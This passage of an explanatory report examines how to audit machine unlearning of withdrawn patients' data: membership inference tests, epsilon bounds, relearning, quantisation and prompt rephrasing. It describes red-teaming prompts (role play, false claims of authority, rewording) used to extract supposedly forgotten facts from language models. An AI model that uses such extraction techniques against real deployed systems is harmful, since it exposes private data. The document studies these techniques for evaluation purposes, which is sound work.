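Porter and colleagues suggest full retraining as the default for small models, and for high-risk ones where the number of deletions allows it. Where a provider expects many deletions, they recommend sharding from the start. They think approximate methods may be inadequate when a patient has withdrawn consent, and that the provider may then need to use a certified method, retrain the model fully or retire it.

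For this hospital, with 60 withdrawals a year, ordinary retraining looks like the best choice for the scan model. The hospital could leave withdrawn patients' data out of the next scheduled version, which it would have to test anyway. For the text model, it could move patients' notes into a retrieval store and redo any fine-tuning it still needs, starting from the original weights. The main drawback for patients is the wait. If someone withdraws just after a yearly release, their data would stay in the working model for almost another year.

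## Can membership inference show that a record is gone?

Approximate methods come without a proof, so someone has to test whether they worked. The usual test is membership inference, which relies on models tending to be more confident about records they trained on.

High confidence alone is poor evidence that a model still retains a record. If the hospital's model is 98% sure that a withdrawn patient's scan shows pneumonia, that may only mean the pneumonia is obvious. An auditor needs to know how confident a model would be about this particular scan if it had never trained on it.

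### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, estimate this by training many models. Their likelihood-ratio attack is still the main benchmark, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). An auditor who wanted to test the hospital's model for one patient's scan would:

1. Train many shadow models, which imitate the hospital's model by using the same training procedure on similar data. About half of them train on her scan and the rest don't.
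2. Run each shadow model on her scan, note the probability p that it gives the correct diagnosis, and convert this to a score, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% becomes 0, 88% becomes 2 and 98.2% becomes 4. The conversion spreads out probabilities close to 100%, and the scores then roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models trained with her scan, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
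4. Calculate the score s that the hospital's own model gives her scan, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

The result is the likelihood ratio:

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)

N is the height of a bell curve with the given mean μ and variance σ². Suppose the models trained with her scan have an average s of 4, those trained without it have an average of 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the hospital's model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 98%, s is about 3.9 and the ratio is about 6. An auditor who thought both possibilities equally likely beforehand should now think it 86% likely that the model trained on her scan.

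That may not be enough for an accusation. To wrongly flag only 1% of models that never used her scan, the auditor must set the threshold at a score of about 4.3, or 98.7% confidence. The hospital's model would not be flagged. At that threshold, the test flags 37% of the models that did train on her scan.

A better attack may exist, because this one reduces each model to a single number and assumes that those numbers follow a bell curve. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test detects more models at the same false positive rate than a likelihood ratio test, but this holds only if the ratio is computed from the full distributions of models.

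Early attacks used the same threshold for every record. Setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves the results, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), because a score that is normal for an easy scan may be suspicious for a hard one.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Many studies reported an attack's accuracy, which is its share of correct guesses on an equal mix of members (records that were in the training data) and non-members. Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to show why this measure can mislead. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and tosses a coin for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first completely exposes a few people, while the second is practically useless.

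They found the same problem in a real attack, which labels a record a member if the model's error on it is low. The attack was 60% accurate on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Yet of the 1% of photographs with the lowest errors, which should have been the most likely members, only 48% were members. None of the 1% with the highest errors were members, so the attack was much better at identifying photographs that the model had not been trained on than ones that it had.

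Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The simple attack found no members at that rate. Their own attack found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates, although its average accuracy was only 63.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best earlier attack.

For an auditor, a false positive means accusing an honest hospital. If the hospital has retrained without its 60 withdrawn patients, and the auditor tests each of them at a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 45%. Keeping that chance at 5% requires a false positive rate of about 0.08% per patient. In the example above, the test would then detect only 13% of the models that trained on the patient's scan, down from 37%.

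### Unlearned, or never used?

After unlearning, everybody knows that the patient's scan was once in the training data. The auditor wants to know whether the unlearned model differs from one trained without the scan.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) adapted the likelihood-ratio attack to this question in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* and called the result U-LiRA. Shadow models in one group train on the record and then unlearn it, while those in the other group train without it. The remaining steps are the same as in the original attack, and if unlearning has worked, the two curves coincide.

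This version can also catch a method that lowers the model's confidence too far, which a test that looked only for unusually high confidence would miss. Suppose the hospital uses gradient ascent, which trains the model to get her scan wrong, and models unlearned this way average −1, or 27% confidence. Models that never used the scan average 2. If the hospital's model scores −1, the ratio is 90 to 1 in favour of the model having unlearned her scan rather than never having used it.

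The "offline" version of the attack, which needs less computation, has this weakness in its standard form. It trains shadow models only on data without the record and flags scores that are unusually high compared with theirs. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues recommend an offline version for unlearning when the full attack takes too much computation. This is reasonable, since by their calculation one earlier evaluation with the full attack took 256 shadow models and 10,000 unlearning runs on each, or more than 2.5 million runs for every method tested. An auditor who uses the offline version should at least flag unusually low scores as well.

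### How weak tests flattered approximate methods

For several years, researchers mostly tested approximate methods with much simpler attacks. Grimes and colleagues found that the most common attack was a basic classifier that used a model's error on a record to predict whether the record came from the forget set. It applied the same rule to every record. Studies almost always reported an average, and methods that passed these tests appeared private.

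Hayes and colleagues checked these results on CIFAR-10. They trained 256 networks, each on a random half of the images, and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per network, each containing 200 images from one category. Before any unlearning, both U-LiRA and the best of the simple attacks were right more than 78% of the time.

After unlearning, the simple attack's accuracy fell below 55% for the two best methods. One was SCRUB, which trains the model to move away from its old answers on the forget set while keeping them on the retain set. The other removes many of the network's weights and fine-tunes the rest on the retain set. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the simple attack's, so someone using only the simple attack might have mistakenly concluded that both methods had nearly succeeded. The simple attack still ranked the methods similarly, so it may be useful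 for choosing between them.

The averages also hid harm to some people. Every method made some of the forgotten pictures easier to identify than before. One method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, also made nearly 70% of the retained pictures easier to identify. If the hospital's method behaved like this, removing 60 patients could make many of the other 99,940 easier to identify.

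*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations often overstated the success of the likelihood-ratio attack by testing it on models that were overconfident about their training data. The paper found that the attack's success closely follows the ratio of a model's error on new data to its error on training data. A carefully trained hospital model would probably leak less than many laboratory models, but an auditor would also have more trouble finding traces of a record in it.

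### Testing the records that are hardest to forget

Hayes and colleagues chose their forget sets at random within a category, so most of the pictures were probably ordinary. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead chose pictures that networks had memorised strongly. The network unlearns these pictures together with others it had barely memorised, and their framework, RULI, then tests the strongly memorised ones one at a time.

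The table shows how many unlearned pictures RULI identified on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false positive rate. Perfect forgetting would give 1%.

| Unlearning method | Random pictures | Strongly memorised pictures, unlearned with ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| Removing weights, then fine-tuning | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 8.5% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 7% | 22.8% |
| Gradient ascent and ordinary training combined | 4% | 18.5% |

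Naderloui and colleagues suspect that this happens because the methods process the forget set in batches and average the changes, and the averaged change may be too small to erase the pictures that left the strongest trace. The traces left by the hospital's 60 patients would vary in the same way, so testing the patients as a group could miss the few who most need the test.

Most of the improvement came from choosing strongly memorised pictures. Against SCRUB, U-LiRA identified 1.1% of pictures from a single category, but 8.6% of the strongly memorised ones. RULI's own attack identified 11.8% of the strongly memorised pictures.

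RULI also separates two comparisons that U-LiRA combines. It measures the privacy leak by comparing an unlearned record with one that was never in the training data. It uses unlearned models for both records, because unlearning can change a model's outputs even on records it was never trained on. RULI measures how well an unlearning method imitates retraining by comparing unlearned models with models retrained without the record. The method that removes weights did very well on privacy, with a true positive rate of 1.4%, but poorly on imitation, with 23.3%.

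By the usual definition of unlearning, that method failed. But removing weights changes a network's answers in general, so the forgotten pictures may not be what makes it differ from a retrained network. A fairer test might also remove weights from the reference model, which Sarmasarkar and colleagues' definition would allow.

RULI also found that unlearning reduced accuracy on the records that stayed. Retrained networks correctly classified 96% of the strongly memorised pictures in the retain set, while the unlearned networks averaged about 65%. In a hospital, the affected records could belong to unusual patients who had agreed to leave their data in.

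### A test that retraining always passes

A model retrained from scratch without the forget set should score perfectly on any test of forgetting, but it may not when the test is ordinary membership inference. Suppose an attack tends to label blurred scans as members. If 30% of the forget set is blurred and only 20% of a comparison group is, the attack will label more of the forget set as members, by up to ten percentage points. It will therefore seem to detect the forget set even if the model was trained on neither group.

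*A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025) evaluates unlearning methods with a game of the kind that cryptographers use to define security. One player divides the data into a retain set, a forget set and an unused set of the same size as the forget set, trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The other player, the attacker, receives the unlearned model and records from either the forget set or the unused set, and guesses which set they came from. The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often he answers "unused" for records from the forget set and for records from the unused set, averaged over every possible division of the data. The unlearning method's score is 1 minus the largest advantage that any attacker can achieve.

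Each record is equally likely to be in either set, so a bias towards blurred scans cancels out. Retraining therefore scores exactly 1 against every attack.

Nobody can try every division, so Tu and colleagues use two. They run the game once, swap the forget set and the unused set, and run it again. In the blurred-scan example, the advantage is +10 points in the first run and −10 in the second, which averages to zero. They prove that retraining still scores 1 with this swap, and that two random divisions wouldn't guarantee that score.

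On CIFAR-10, retraining scored 0.993 in practice. The best approximate method, which weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, scored 0.888. Strangely, a conventional score based on membership inference was higher for doing nothing than for any of the six approximate methods on the same networks.

Under the new score, a model from which nothing had been removed still got 0.587. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to weak attacks, and they did not use the likelihood-ratio attack. Their score is therefore best for comparing methods. They also prove that an (ε, δ) certificate limits the advantage to 2 × (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)). With a tiny δ, this limit is about 0.1 when ε is 0.1, but it exceeds 1, and so is uninformative, once ε passes about 1.1.

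### From a successful attack to a lower bound on ε

An auditor can also turn an attack's results into a statement about ε. Rearranging the inequality behind certified unlearning gives:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

If a test flags 10% of unlearned models and 1% of reference models, and δ is negligible, ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3.

This assumes that the auditor knows both rates exactly. With a limited number of trials, the auditor has to use the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate. Clopper–Pearson intervals are a standard way to calculate these from counts of successes and failures. For observed rates of 10% and 1%, the intervals give the following bounds at 95% confidence.

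| Trials of each kind | True positive rate, at least | False positive rate, at most | ε, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 1.8% | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 1.2% | 2.0 |

The same rates from 100 trials of each kind would not prove anything. Each trial should be a separate training run, because records tested on the same model share its random variation. The auditor also has to choose the threshold beforehand using other models, since picking the best one afterwards would exaggerate the result.

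Sarmasarkar and colleagues get more information from each run by testing many pieces of data together. They split the candidate data into batches and choose half of the batches at random. They train a model on those batches and the retain set, unlearn the batches, and try to infer from the unlearned model which half they chose.

With six batches, there are 20 ways to choose three. If the method forgets perfectly, the auditor can only guess, and will be right 5% of the time. A certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0 means that each choice produces models within a factor of e of the same reference distribution, so any two choices differ by at most a factor of e², and the chance of naming the right one is at most e²/(e² + 19), or 28%. If an auditor is reliably right more often than that, ε must be greater than 1. In the full audit, partly correct answers also count, the auditor can skip uncertain batches,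 and the calculation allows for luck so that the lower bound on ε has at most a 5% chance of being too high.

They audited approximate methods on two tasks. In the first, a network sorted CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 categories. They chose 4,500 photographs as candidates for removal, either at random or mostly from categories that were rare in the retain set. The second task used a small language model trained on the lines of 300 Shakespeare characters, 33 of whom were candidates for removal. The table shows the lower bounds on ε.

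| Method | CIFAR-100, random pictures | CIFAR-100, separate categories | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based correction | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

A fourth method alternated ordinary training with gradient ascent. On the separate categories, its bound rose from 0 to 18 and then to 66 as the ascent steps became less frequent. On Shakespeare, the bound ranged from 0.17 to 14.4 and was lowest at the most aggressive setting.

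The Hessian-based method, which corrects the weights much as Guo and colleagues' does, has a certificate for convex models. The network wasn't convex, and the method got the worst result of all. A provider could easily quote a valid proof for a model that doesn't meet its conditions, and the audit caught this mistake.

By contrast, the bounds were small for certified methods whose conditions held. The bound for Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning stayed at about zero in every setting, and the bounds for Mu and Klabjan's rewind method never contradicted its certificates.

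The gap is real, but it is smaller than it looks from the numbers. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited the approximate methods with single pictures, but they audited the certified ones with six batches of 750 because noise hides smaller batches too well. Even a perfect auditor could not have reported an ε above about 3.2 with six batches and 100 runs, whereas the ceiling with thousands of single pictures was over 1,000. The bound of 80 applies to a forget set of 2,250 pictures. An average of less than 0.04 per picture could add up to that, so the bound does not mean that each picture was badly exposed.

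A bound near zero is also weak evidence of forgetting. The noisy fine-tuning audit gave one even when the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000, which is no protection. The method may have removed much more of the data's influence than its certificate required, or the audit may have been too weak to detect what remained. On simpler models where the theory is more exact, the audits' bounds were still well below the certified values. In one case, the bound was only 2.5 for a method certified at ε = 10.

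A successful attack can therefore refute a claim of forgetting, but a failed attack cannot prove one.

### Do unlearned records look like unseen ones?

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, raise a more basic objection. Many audits train a classifier to tell members from non-members, then apply it to unlearned records. If it labels a record a non-member, the auditor counts that record as forgotten. But unlearning can leave a record resembling neither group. The classifier was not trained on such records, so its label may mean little. Sun and colleagues prove that the bound on such a classifier's error grows with the difference between the records it was trained on and the ones it audits.

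This is a serious problem for the simple attacks that made approximate methods look more effective than they were. It is less serious for U-LiRA and RULI, whose shadow models include examples of unlearned records, although Sun and colleagues think such changes don't fully solve it.

They propose dropping the classifier. Their method takes the numbers that the network computes internally for each record, and treats the unlearned records as a mixture:

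unlearned ≈ (1 − ρ) × members + ρ × non-members

The method then finds the ρ between 0 and 1 that best matches the data. A ρ of 0.9 would mean the forget set looks 90% like data the model never used. The method takes very little compute because it needs no shadow models. It repeats the calculation on random resamples of the forget set to give a range for ρ. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it consistently did better than the audits based on membership inference.

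The objection that led to the mixture also applies to the mixture itself. If unlearned records can look like neither group, no mixture of the two will describe them. Suppose members average 4 on some measure, non-members average 2, and gradient ascent has pushed the forget set down to −1. A method that matched these averages would choose ρ = 1, the closest value allowed, and report complete forgetting of records that are still easy to pick out. The real method compares more than one average, but it restricts ρ in the same way. The range wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it accounts only for chance in which records were sampled.

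From a single ρ for 60 patients, the hospital also can't tell whether it removed 90% of each patient's influence, or all of it for 54 patients and none for six. If the withdrawn patients have rarer diseases than the comparison group, the two groups may look different even after perfect retraining. SMI seems useful as a quick check that a method has had some effect, but not as a replacement for tests of individual records.

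### Language models

The likelihood-ratio attack can work very well on a language model that learned the records during fine-tuning. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers and 300 special examples: 100 with invented private facts, such as a named person's salary, 100 with false answers, and 100 random strings of characters. They confirmed that the model had memorised all 300, then tried to remove each group with gradient ascent or further training on the remaining data.

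Neither method worked against U-LiRA. With further training on the remaining data, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for the private facts and the false answers. The random strings were hardest to detect after two passes through the data, but then became easier to detect as the model did unusually badly on them. Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent this by stopping the unlearning of each string once the model did as badly on it as models that had never trained on it. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time, probably because unlearning the other strings kept affecting the ones they had stopped unlearning.

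Naderloui and colleagues had similar success with two small models, one with only 70 million weights. The models had memorised seven-token sequences from Wikipedia articles, and RULI identified up to 54% of the sequences they were supposed to have forgotten, at a 1% false positive rate. The 54% is a rough figure, because each group in this test had 250 sequences and a 1% false positive rate therefore means only two or three false alarms.

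It is much harder to test whether a text was in a large model's original training data, because an auditor would have to train the whole model many times with and without the text. That would be too expensive to do for one patient. Naderloui and colleagues say that attacks on individual records may be impractical at this scale, and that existing audits may miss some of what large models leak. An attack that finds little sign of a record in such a model is therefore particularly poor evidence that the model has forgotten it.

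Copied text causes a further difficulty. If the hospital removes a discharge summary but a referral letter that repeats it stays in the training data, the two curves will nearly coincide. The test will correctly show that the summary made little difference, but the model may still have learned the patient's diagnosis from the letter.

The hospital's text model is closer to the model in the PaLM 2 experiment, because it learned from patients' notes only during fine-tuning. An auditor could start from the general-purpose weights and fine-tune a few dozen copies, some with a patient's notes and some without. The test would probably work less well than it did on PaLM 2, which the researchers had trained on the examples 15 times to make it memorise them.

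### What an auditor can do for one patient

Before looking at the hospital's model, an auditor should use the shadow models to check whether the test could work for this patient at all. If the curves with and without her scan almost coincide, as they would for most patients, the auditor should report that her case is untestable. She may take some comfort in knowing that an outsider using the same test couldn't tell either.

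For an unusual patient, the auditor can compare the hospital's model with three groups of shadow models: those that still include her scan, those that have unlearned it, and those that never used it. Suppose the scores follow the earlier curves, averaging 4 for models that include her scan and 2 for models that never used it. If the hospital says it has retrained and its model scores 5, the odds are 55 to 1 that her scan is still in the training data. Only about one in 700 models retrained without her scan would score that high.

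A score of 2 would favour removal by about 7 to 1, but only if the hospital had not tampered with the result. A hospital that knew which scan the auditor would use could train its model to be less confident about that scan without removing the rest of her data's influence.

The result of a membership inference test can also depend on chance. Hayes and colleagues unlearned the same picture in 100 networks that differed only in the order of the training data. U-LiRA usually detected that the picture had been in the training data, but it was wrong about ten of the networks. A patient has only the one model that the hospital deployed, and the test could be right or wrong about that model.

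If a patient contributed several scans, the auditor should test them together. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) uses the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as the score, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues add up such logarithms across a batch. Weak evidence from each of twelve scans may then add up to strong evidence. Scans of the same person resemble each other, so the auditor has to set the threshold using whole patients instead of treating the scans as independent.

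The audit requires the training code, the patient's records, plenty of similar data and perhaps 200 shadow models, and it can itself expose patients' information. If each shadow model leaves out a random half of the patients, the same 200 can serve all 60 people who withdrew, but testing the unlearning method would require additional models. Even so, the hospital would train its scan model hundreds of times to check a method meant to avoid one retraining. That could be worthwhile if the hospital planned to use the method for years, but for a single year's withdrawals, retraining would take much less computation.

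## Can forgotten information be brought back?

A patient whose notes were used to train a hospital's text model may care more about whether the model can still reveal their contents than about whether anyone can detect her record. If an auditor asks the model about her, a refusal or a vague answer is weak evidence that the information is gone, because the weights may still hold it. In a relearning test, the auditor trains the unlearned model a little further and asks again.

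### How a relearning test works

Suppose the auditor has 20 questions about details in her notes, such as the date of an operation or a drug she couldn't tolerate. The auditor then:

1. puts the questions to the unlearned model and counts the correct answers;
2. trains the model briefly on related material that contains none of the answers, such as other parts of her notes;
3. puts the same questions to it again;
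4. repeats all of this with a reference model, which trained only on the retain set.

The reference model is the control needed to tell whether the extra training brought back old information or supplied new information. For example, if the related material says that a patient takes metformin, a common diabetes drug, almost any medical model trained on it could infer that she has diabetes.

Suppose the unlearned model's score rises from 10% to 70%, and the reference model's from 10% to 15%. Both start at 10% because some answers are easy to guess. The new material explains about 5 points of the unlearned model's rise, so the other 55 must come from something in its weights that the reference model lacks. The table compares this with other possible results.

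| Unlearned model | Reference model | What the result implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 70% | 10% to 15% | The weights still held information from her notes |
| 10% to 70% | 10% to 70% | The new material gave the answers away, so the test is uninformative |
| 10% to 15% | 10% to 15% | There is no sign of leftover information, though other material might still bring some back |
| 10% to 10% | 10% to 15% | The unlearned model may be unusually hard to train, so information could remain |

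On a 20-question test, 70% against 15% means 14 correct answers against 3. If the two models were equally likely to get each question right, a gap that large in the unlearned model's favour would occur less than once in a thousand tests. A result of 30% against 15%, or 6 correct answers against 3, would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. One patient's notes may contain too few testable details for the test to detect a small leak.

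### Invented authors and random birthdays

Much of the evidence comes from TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a 2024 benchmark that contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a language model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them from other data.

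In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to remove information about ten invented authors from Phi-1.5, a small language model. They then trained it on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked for the other titles. After unlearning, the model gave the title of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's book "Le Petit Sultan" as "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of relearning, it gave the correct title again, although the relearning material never mentioned that book.

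The original Phi-1.5, which had never been trained on TOFU, served as a control and produced none of the missing titles after the same training. The unlearned model's success rate was 40% after 30 steps, 30% after 48 and 20% after 60. The rate fell because longer training made the model copy the new material. By step 48 it was producing "Promise by the River Algiers", a variation on the one title it had just been trained on. An auditor who trains the model for too long could therefore miss information that a shorter test would have found.

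These percentages are based on few answers because they cover only ten authors. The control was also not quite a reference model, because it hadn't been trained on the other 190 authors and so was less likely to produce titles in TOFU's style. That difference is unlikely to explain exact matches, though.

Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning makes each forgotten word less likely but leaves the links between words in place. To test this, they had another model memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". They made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, then trained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, "Mark" came back in every test after 17 steps. It came back in 97% of tests with five appearances, 23% with three, and none with one. A diagnosis that doctors repeat in every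 letter may therefore be easier to bring back than a remark a nurse wrote down once.

Earlier studies had often measured how quickly a model relearned the forgotten data itself. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this has no reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many steps would show that the information was hidden and not gone. They define removal as:

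I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y denotes the answer to a question, θ the trained model's weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a patient's operation had taken place on a different day, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different. The definition works only for details that nobody could guess from the rest of the data.

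In one study, researchers split a set of unrelated facts into five groups, made an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn all five, then retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Because the facts were unrelated, learning 628 of them should not have taught the model the other 157. For facts learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model after the same extra training.

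Unlearning worked better on random birthdays of invented people, which the model had learned only in fine-tuning. Recovery was still high after RMU, which scrambles a model's internal numbers. But it was below 35% after two other methods, one combining gradient ascent with ordinary training and the other training the model on wrong answers. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same recovery training. If the original model knew nearly all of the birthdays, a recovery rate of 35% is hardly better than guessing.

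This is mildly encouraging for the hospital, whose text model also learned patients' notes in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse, though they tested only one such dataset. Models also learn TOFU's fictional author profiles through fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues brought back some of the book titles. The hospital would have to test its own model and method.

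Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect information they knew was still in the model. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%, and relearning raised it to 83%. The test might still miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the model.

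### Storing the weights less precisely

Forgotten information can also return with no further training at all. Providers often quantise a language model, meaning that they round its weights so that it takes up less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can reverse unlearning. The usual rounding rule is:

rounded weight = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

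Here w is a weight, max|w| is the largest weight in its group, N is the number of bits per weight, and Δ is the gap between permitted values. If the largest weight is 200, the gap is 25 at four bits and about 1.6 at eight. Suppose unlearning changed one weight from 30 to 28. At four bits, both values round to 25 and the change disappears, but at eight bits they round to 29.7 and 28.1, so the change remains.

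Most unlearning methods change the weights very little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. After four-bit rounding, many of the unlearned model's weights are therefore the same as the original's. Models unlearned with methods that tried to preserve other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at four bits. Eight-bit rounding made little difference.

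These experiments used news articles and the Harry Potter novels instead of personal records, but they included the right control. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely each model's continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text.

| Model | Full precision | Four bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
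| Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with outputs on the retain set held steady | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation, with outputs on the retain set held steady | 12.4 | 70.9 |

Rounding hardly affected the retrained model, so the text recovered in the last three rows must have survived in the weights. The average of 83% overstates the problem somewhat, because it includes information that a reference model would also contain. The retrained model scored about half as high as the original on questions about the novels' content, probably because its retain set included fan pages about the same characters.

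Rounding a model's weights can restore forgotten information even when nobody is attacking the model. A clinic with small computers might install a four-bit copy of the hospital's text model and accidentally restore the details of a patient who withdrew consent. The hospital should therefore test every version that it or anyone else will run. Rounding takes little computing compared with training, so there is little reason to skip this test.

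### Relearning studies from 2026

Hu and colleagues found that further training restored forgotten information better when the training material was related to the forgotten data. A later paper, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), reports that a shared topic plays only a limited part and that shared sentence structure matters more. When every forgotten answer has the same form, training on other sentences of that form can bring the answers back.

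This finding is awkward for a hospital because discharge summaries follow a template. If the explanation is right, fine-tuning the text model on next month's summaries could restore details from the summary of a patient who withdrew consent, even if the new summaries concern different people and diseases. A relearning test for the hospital should include this kind of routine update.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared how well different kinds of training material bring back forgotten content, using TOFU and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A model could look robust after more training on the retain set, yet return most of the forgotten content when the extra training also included forgotten examples. Paraphrases and other indirect material recovered far less. Training on the forgotten examples can teach them to the model again, so comparison with a reference model is essential.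 The study used a separate reference model for each forget set.

The results also depended heavily on the training settings. A step size that was too small recovered nothing, and one that was too large ruined the model. Three of the five optimisers (the rules that turn errors into changes to the weights) recovered too little for the test to count as an attack. A provider could use one of those three and truthfully report that nothing came back. Before relying on a negative result, an auditor should confirm that the same settings can recover information from a model known to retain it, as Deeb and Roger did with their half-frozen model.

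Testers can usually recover some forgotten information after common approximate methods are used, and how much depends on the method, the data and the tester's skill. Nearly all of this work uses invented people or published text, so it is unclear how well the percentages apply to real medical notes, which contain more repetition and more facts that can be inferred from one another.

### Changing only the question

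A patient might worry more about ordinary users, who can't retrain the hospital's model but can rephrase their questions. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a model unlearned with gradient ascent reproduced an average of 19 tokens of a memorised passage when given the original prompt, 35 when the prompt started or stopped at a different point in the passage, and 31 when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from the key words in a question, so emphasising those words can restore the answer.

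The largest recovery rates come from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026), by a team from the University of Massachusetts and Microsoft. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) presented the work to a wider audience. The team fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion weights on all 200 TOFU authors and compared six methods of making it forget some of them. Two methods changed only the prompt and did badly on TOFU's own measure once the forget set grew, so the team put only the other four through a harder test.

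That measure is called forget quality. For each question, TOFU compares how likely the model finds several wrong answers with how likely it finds a reworded correct one:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the correct answer

A model trained on information about an author might give his correct birthplace a probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones an average of 0.04, for a wrong-to-correct ratio of 0.1. A model never trained on that information should give a ratio closer to 1. A statistical test compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of a reference model. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) explains that forget quality is the p-value of this test, so a high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the two models.

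TOFU's usual pass mark is a p-value above 0.1, which is easy to reach with few questions. The harder test covered the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors. At that size, the distributions of the two models' ratios can be about 27 percentage points apart at their widest gap and still pass. With 400 questions, the limit is about 9 points. Three of the four methods also scored above 0.94 with 400 questions, so the small sample doesn't fully explain the high scores.

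For the harder test, another language model wrote and revised eight kinds of prompts. Some used role play or claimed special authority, while others reworded the question or asked the model to complete a text. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
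| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| Unprotected model | not applicable | 87.5% |

The study's scores suggest that unlearning achieved almost nothing, but they may overstate recovery because no reference model received the same prompts and some answers are easy to guess. In the study's main example, the model replied that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The judge scored this as complete recovery, but a model not trained on his data might guess the same from his surname. In another reply, the model made up professions for his parents, a "renowned architect" and a "respected journalist". The judge gave this reply 0.739, although the data listed them as a florist and a game developer. A person who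 checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven.

Other replies are hard to explain as guesses. One named the French literary prize that the invented author had won, and another repeated a long sentence about a second author almost word for word. If guessing explained most of the results, the same easy questions should have scored highest under every method, but the scores for different methods were almost unrelated. The leak is therefore probably real, but we don't know how much of the 73% to 84% a reference model would also have produced.

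It is also unclear how much the clever prompting added. One of the eight kinds of prompt was little more than the direct question with a request for a full factual answer, and it recovered 77.5% to 82.5%. Forget quality depends on the probabilities of prepared answers, not on what the model writes, so some of the gap between the two columns may come from the difference in measures. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), whose *OpenUnlearning* framework supplied the benchmark scores, acknowledge that it is difficult to measure reliably whether unlearning has occurred.

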